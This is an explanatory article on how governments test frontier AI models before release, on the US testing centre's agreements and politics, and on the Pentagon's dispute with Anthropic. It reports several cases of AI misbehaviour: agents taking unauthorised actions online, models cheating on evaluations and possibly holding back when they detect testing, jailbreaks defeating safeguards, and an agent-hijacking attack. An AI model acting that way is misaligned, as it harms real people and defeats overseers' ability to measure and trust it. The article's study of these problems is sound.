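# Government policy toward frontier AI developers and pre-deployment testing of dangerous capabilities

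## What governments test for before an AI model is released

Pre-deployment testing measures what a new artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, and how well its safeguards work, before its developer releases it to outside users. Companies run most of these tests themselves. The British government began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24, and the United States followed in 2024. The European Union and China have since written their own rules for developers. The main worry is that a publicly available model might help some users break into computer networks or build weapons.

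Governments test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable large-scale harm. They also try to defeat the safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) that keep the model from giving dangerous help. A model can have both dangerous capabilities and strong safeguards, so testers have to measure the two separately.

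Governments test for a fairly short list of dangers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose two kinds of misuse for its early pre-deployment testing, hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024 under its former name, that both could cause significant harm on a large scale if left unchecked.

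### Why hacking ability is hard to govern

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets an outsider take control of it or steal from it. Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in much the same way, and an attacker could use a defender's findings to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on over 100 experts, gives two examples of AI finding vulnerabilities for defenders. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical memory flaw in a widely used database engine. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted.

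It is hard to draw a line between permitted and forbidden help with hacking. A filter that blocks every request about hacking also blocks the engineers who defend hospitals and banks, and a filter that tries to separate attackers from defenders has to rely on guesses about users' intentions. Attackers can also avoid strict filters by switching to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used.

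Biology poses a similar dilemma, since the same knowledge can be used to make weapons and medicines. But someone who gets good advice from a model on making a biological weapon still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill, while in a cyberattack the model's output can be the working tool.

### A government test, step by step

A test starts when the developer lets government staff query the unreleased model, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 statement from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Testers use these versions because safeguards sometimes fail, and because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it.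 *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an AISI review of 6,390 transcripts from earlier tests, lists refusals and faulty use of tools among the problems found.

Testing models with fewer restrictions carries its own risk. AISI has switched off developers' hacking filters and given models access to the open internet to see what a capable attacker could get out of them. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise in July 2026. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

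Once the testers have access, they set the model tasks. The simplest are question sets. For example, a model might troubleshoot a laboratory procedure in writing, and the testers compare its answers with those of specialists. For hacking, the usual short exercise is "capture the flag", in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These exercises are easy to automate, which helps a lot when time is short. The institute bet early on automated tests partly because it needed to make the most of pre-deployment access, according to its talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

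Short exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps together, so testers also build simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's range "The Last Ones" copies a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

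Some risks are tested with human subjects in an uplift trial. One group attempts a task with the model's help and another with only the internet, and the difference in their results measures how much the model adds. Researchers cannot lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks with similar steps, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier trials found little or no effect, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially.

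Much of a tester's skill goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite the prompts, supply tools such as a command line, sample many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A test with too little elicitation can therefore miss a dangerous capability that a persistent criminal would find.

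Test results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, a model may use on a task. Testers normally cap this number. AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* that no model it tested finished "The Last Ones" with a cap below 30 million tokens. For one recent model, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, with no change to the model itself, increased the length of hacking tasks it could reliably complete from about 40 minutes of expert work to about four hours.

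The testers then compare the results with a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or some other response. Developers set most published thresholds. For example, OpenAI labels a model "High capability" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Test results seldom show clearly whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found no definitive evidence of a dangerous level of ability, but the company released the model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified government threshold for hacking ability.

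Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which may repair a safeguard, restrict access to the model or do nothing. The trade association techUK (2024) stressed that AISI meant its findings as early warnings, did not label models "safe" or "unsafe", and left the decision to release with the company. A government can impose consequences for a bad result only if it has some other power to do so.

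### What ten failed attempts prove

If a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack, its success rate is probably low, but it may still be able to succeed.

Let p be the model's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed over a very long run. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail ten times running in about 35% of such tests. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, statisticians look for the p at which ten failures would happen only 5% of the time:

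(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails all ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related research, where small numbers of trials cause the same problem, gives the general formula for this limit after n failures as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For larger n, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

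| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate (95% limit) | Chance of at least one success in ten new tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

The right-hand column matters most for security, since an attacker can usually try again. Even a model that fails a hundred tests in a row could still have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

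A short testing period makes these problems worse. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", so a hundred attempts could use 10 billion tokens to test one version of one model on one task. The version may also change. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the first Mythos Preview it tested could not complete its second range, "Cooling Tower", but a newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Showing that a model is safe also takes longer than showing that it is dangerous, because one verified success shows that the model can complete a task, while a week of failures only lowers the upper limit on its likely success rate.

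Better tests can partly make up for fewer attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against a dangerous model and once in ten against a harmless one. If it fails once, the odds that the model is harmless rise ninefold. Suppose a tester instead uses a fixed list of prompts that draws a harmful response once in a thousand tries from the riskier model and half as often from the safer one. The tester would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to get the same evidence. This is a good argument for using limited testing time on skilled elicitation before repetition. However, the calculation assumes that testers know how a dangerous model would behave, and with a new model they may not.

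Testers can also save effort by splitting a long attack into stages and starting the model from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what testers could conclude from ten failures at each of four stages. The result depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. If each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that the whole attack has at most a 1% chance of succeeding within 169 single-stage attempts. If the attacker keeps all progress, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Intruders often do keep some progress, such as a stolen password, so the lower figure deserves attention.

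All these limits assume that each failure was a fair test of the model's ability. A run that hit its token cap is weak evidence of what a better-funded attacker could do. A run in which the model held back is also weak evidence, and models can often tell when they are being tested. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, a result discussed in *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. Successes can also mislead, because every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. Staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing, which slows the work, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

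Developers' own reports are also hard to interpret because companies count attempts differently. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several published results near zero. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 tries at each. A reported "0%" is close to useless without the number of attempts.

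### Why governments test when developers already do

Governments have knowledge that companies lack, because much of the relevant information about weapons and about how hostile states use AI is classified. Private researchers who study weapons too closely also risk breaking national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical arms. NIST says that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, with specialists from across government taking part.

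The other common argument for government testing is independence. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and it also decides how much outsiders learn about its results. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs because of faith in an institution rather than verifiable evidence. That principle applies to governments too. Their tests provide a useful second opinion but are hardly neutral, because official testers depend on developers for access, publish only part of what they find, and have interests of their own. NIST, for example, lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements.

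Early warning seems to be the strongest reason to test models for hacking ability. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that learns what a closed model can do before its release therefore has a few months to tell hospitals, banks and software makers what to fix before open-weight models give similar abilities to people whom no developer can monitor.

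### The instruments governments hold

The United States and Britain usually rely on voluntary agreements, the least restrictive policy option. A developer grants access to its model and gets expert feedback in return. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Officials can set up such agreements quickly and revise them as models change, but a developer can decline to join, or leave.

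A government has more leverage as a buyer, at least over companies that want its business, because it can demand test results before it signs a contract or refuse to buy. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has worked with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, on ways to evaluate AI systems.

Export controls legally limit the supply of sensitive goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They bind a company whether or not it has signed an agreement. But because they restrict only foreign recipients, they are poorly suited to a model that would be just as dangerous if a domestic criminal used it.

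Only a statute can require every developer within a country's jurisdiction to test its models and disclose the results, and penalize those that don't. Legislation is also the slowest instrument. Bengio and colleagues point out that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

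## The US testing centre and its agreements with developers

The Commerce Department set up its small AI testing centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the name used here throughout) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has only ever tested unreleased models with their developers' agreement.

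### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, days before the Commerce Department set up the centre. The order was the first federal measure to require AI developers to tell the government about models in training.

The duty applied to any company training, or planning to train, a large enough model. The company had to describe the training and how it protected the work from theft and sabotage. It also had to say who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and report the results of its own red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

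"Large enough" meant more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because such models are usually much smaller. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed a training run would reach the main threshold in

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

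Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed. At 40% of it, the same run would take about 29 days.

A threshold based on computation is practical because a company can work out before training starts whether it will cross the line. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because training methods improve and a later model can reach the same ability with less computation and stay under the threshold.

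The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Biden used the power to collect information. Critics objected that Congress had not intended a Korean War law to be used to supervise commercial software. Even on the administration's reading, the order did not require companies to hand over models for government testing or give any official the power to stop a release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to report quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

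Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House argued that the order burdened developers unnecessarily and held back innovation. The revocation ended the reporting duty, but CAISI stayed open and kept its access to models because the companies had granted that access by agreement.

### The 2024 agreements and the first joint tests

CAISI announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Both companies promised CAISI access to their major new models before and after release, and agreed to joint research on measuring and reducing risks. CAISI planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, to give them feedback.

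The two institutes published their first joint report that November, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tested before its October release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the results with those of earlier models.

CAISI tested hacking ability with 40 public capture-the-flag challenges. Claude solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 14 (35%), too small a difference to show which was better. In another exercise, models tried to improve machine-learning programs, on a scale where 100% stood for the best improvement by humans. Claude averaged 57%, and the best comparison model averaged 48%. The clearest result was that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked against the tested version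 in most cases.

In December 2024 the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, this time without evaluating its safeguards. o1 solved 18 of the same 40 challenges (45%), including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. In both reports, the institutes warned that their testing time and resources had been limited.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because models have improved so much. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published figures from a harder test, built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

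Access after release has also been useful. In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI an early look at ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and a virtual computer for its user. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. At first, neither seemed usable because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the agent's computer remotely and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

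That was a success for the agreements, but the problem was a software flaw, which has an obvious remedy that costs the company little. If testers find instead that a model is good at hacking, the developer has to choose between stronger safeguards, restricted access and delay, any of which can lose it customers.

### A new name and new agreements

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the June 2025 renaming as a break with the previous administration. According to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*, he said that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still check that commercial systems met national security standards.

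CAISI's mission statement puts national security first. The centre is supposed to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to compare American and foreign systems, test whether rivals' models contain backdoors (hidden ways to control them), and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The current version of the statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, uses "SI" instead of "AI", in line with a later order from Trump.

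Renaming the centre changed its tests of American models less than Lutnick implied, because it had been testing for hacking and biological risks from the start. The larger change was its new job of tracking foreign competition. CAISI now tests American developers' products and helps promote them abroad, and these duties could conflict when an American model does badly in a test.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. They also cover the classified testing and the versions with reduced safeguards described earlier. According to NIST, CAISI had by then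 completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were unreleased. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

Specialists from other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 and CAISI chairs. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten national laboratories. CAISI's staff know how to test models, but most of the people who know which answers would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon work elsewhere in government. To help fill this gap, TRAINS members can assist with an evaluation directly or comment on the results.

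The announcement soon disappeared from Commerce's website. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found an error message in its place and later a link to CAISI's home page. Commerce gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished a new executive order on AI. The agreements seem to have survived, since CAISI continued testing models.

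### What the agreements do not give the centre

CAISI cannot make developers sign agreements or compel those that haven't signed to supply models. If a test goes badly, it cannot order fixes or delay the release. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

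In June 2026 the government cut off access to two Anthropic models using export controls, which are administered by a different part of the Commerce Department from CAISI. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome, and that senior officials and business leaders close to the president largely settled it among themselves.

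Transformer also compared the safety documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. This reflects poorly on CAISI, but does not prove that it found nothing. An agency under pressure to keep quiet may give its findings to a company privately, and the company may then leave them out of its document.

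One advantage of the voluntary arrangement is that a developer may be more willing to give a model without safeguards to a technical partner than to a regulator that could use the results against it. OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more money and more responsibilities, which it would be less likely to do if it saw the centre as a threat. But the centre may one day have to report findings that are very unwelcome to companies, which makes their goodwill a weak basis for its work.

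### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he held the post for only four days.

The Commerce Department gave little explanation for the decision. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. It describes Burns as still going through the hiring process, while other accounts say he was already in the job. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of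 its models, and the Wall Street Journal found that some officials also blamed the dispute for his removal.

No official has confirmed that explanation, but it fits the timing, and the administration has given no other specific reason. The episode also shows a difficulty in staffing any such centre, because people who know how to test frontier models have very often worked for a company that builds them. If a past employer's dispute with the government can end an appointment, there are far fewer suitable candidates.

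Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall oversaw the May agreements and resigned after three months, and Commerce confirmed his resignation on 20 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration did not say why Fall left. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, cites reports that the White House ousted both men and asks for the reasons. The evidence for an ouster is much weaker in Fall's case, since Axios and NDTV both reported a resignation. But he left at a low point for the centre. That month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, without naming CAISI as a participant.

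Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while keeping his existing job. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

### The halt to public reports

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a leading role in judging models' hacking ability through a classified process. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

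The halt began in early June, though some later accounts give the impression that it began in August. That impression seems to come from AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which dates Congress's questions about the halt to August. At least one member of Congress objected in June. Budd asked the White House in a letter of 26 June to let the centre keep publishing where possible (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

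Budd, a Republican senator, supported the larger role for the NSA and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that open findings help outside researchers build on one another's work. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had warned American businesses about security weaknesses.

Some secrecy is defensible. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help criminals, and a list of what government testers can't detect would help hostile states. But CAISI's published reports mostly give scores and comparisons, which are much less useful to an attacker than working methods.

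The Journal's sources also described a contest for influence. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing role. OpenAI defended CAISI in talks with the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that an overzealous testing process could slow releases no matter which agency ran it. The White House denied any split. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together".

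The halt was partial. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which CAISI released on 17 July, found that the Chinese open-weight model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about four months earlier. Six days later CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 was already available to users, but Moonshot planned to release its weights by 27 July, after which nobody could withdraw it, so the assessment appeared in time to warn defenders. On AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

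Both July reports concern Chinese models. In August Khanna complained that even these reports no longer included a part the AI Action Plan had asked for, on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda and censor their answers. In November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The order of June 2026 may have changed less for unreleased American models than it first appears. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the only reports of tests on such models among the announcements on NIST's website are the two joint ones from late 2024. The public was therefore learning little about these models from the government well before anyone told CAISI to stop.

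### A budget of $10 million or $15 million

Press reports put CAISI's annual budget at either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether they count a temporary loan on top of its regular funding. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress provided "up to $10,000,000", according to its explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the same amount for each of the two previous years. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The think tank IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation and gets about $15 million.

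The difference between the $10 million and $15 million figures for CAISI's funding also explains why two outlets compare it differently with Britain's AISI. AP writes that CAISI gets about one-eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. These ratios put AISI's budget at about $80 million and just under $90 million, respectively. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

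IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version that could run basic tests on new models. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was $27 million, close to the lower figure. Officials drew up the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed Washington about AI hacking in spring 2026.

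A small budget limits the number and length of test runs and makes hiring difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told AP that in autumn 2026 the administration asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

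Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or bury findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because CAISI had little say in the June decisions as part of Commerce. But an informal reporting line leaves few records. If someone at the White House asked for a change to a finding, outsiders would probably never learn of it, and because most reports are unpublished, they would have nothing to compare the finding with.

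The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the technology's risks. It added that the president would ensure continued American leadership in the field.

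## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was trying to shut Anthropic out of defence work after a dispute over the terms of a military contract. At the same time, CAISI had an agreement to test the company's unreleased models. By March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and the company had sued in two courts. One court has since ruled for Anthropic and the other for the Pentagon.

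### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the dispute in detail. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

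The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser rules than the commercial product. Its usage policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

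In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions in which a mistake could be so grave. He objected to surveillance partly because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing statutes were not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be mass surveillance. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

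The Pentagon mainly argued that the military should decide, within the law, how to use its tools. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. In a statement carried by the radio station WFMD, his spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the Pentagon wanted either of the two uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement.

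Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a more practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly argues that commanders cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

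The two exceptions could constrain the Pentagon even if it wanted neither use, because the law may change, and officials and companies can disagree about what counts as surveillance. In those cases, Anthropic wanted its limits to hold, and the Pentagon did not want to be bound by a supplier's judgement.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used for his reporting rules, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

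These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access requested. In a social media post the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and accused it of putting American lives at risk.

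A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further in his own post. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud provider with one defence contract from selling Anthropic computing power. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

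The General Services Administration quickly suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it ran for other agencies, and agencies including the Treasury and State Departments dropped the company's products. But negotiations continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the designation means in law

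A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts on national security grounds, without going through the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Hegseth issued two designations under separate statutes.

Congress passed the older statute, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that global production of computer equipment had exposed military systems to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute covers sensitive systems for uses such as intelligence, military command and weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

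The newer statute, Section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but it defines the risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
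| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful |

Neither designation makes all use of Claude illegal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that contractors covered by the ban may not provide or use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. It is unclear whether that covers an accounting tool built on Claude, or Claude inside another company's software. Some contractors may remove every Anthropic product to be safe, so Anthropic can lose more business than the designation formally forbids.

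Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns.

### The California case

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the formal determination of 3 March until 19 March.

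Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. The injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by ordinary lawful means (Lin, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her view that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

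On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and its lawyers dropped Michael's argument. They argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

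Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before approving it for use, and nothing in the record showed why those tests would miss sabotage. The government could have made a better argument, since passing a limited number of tests cannot rule out rare or hidden behaviour. But that is true of every developer's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. In her view, that left only the Pentagon's claim that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

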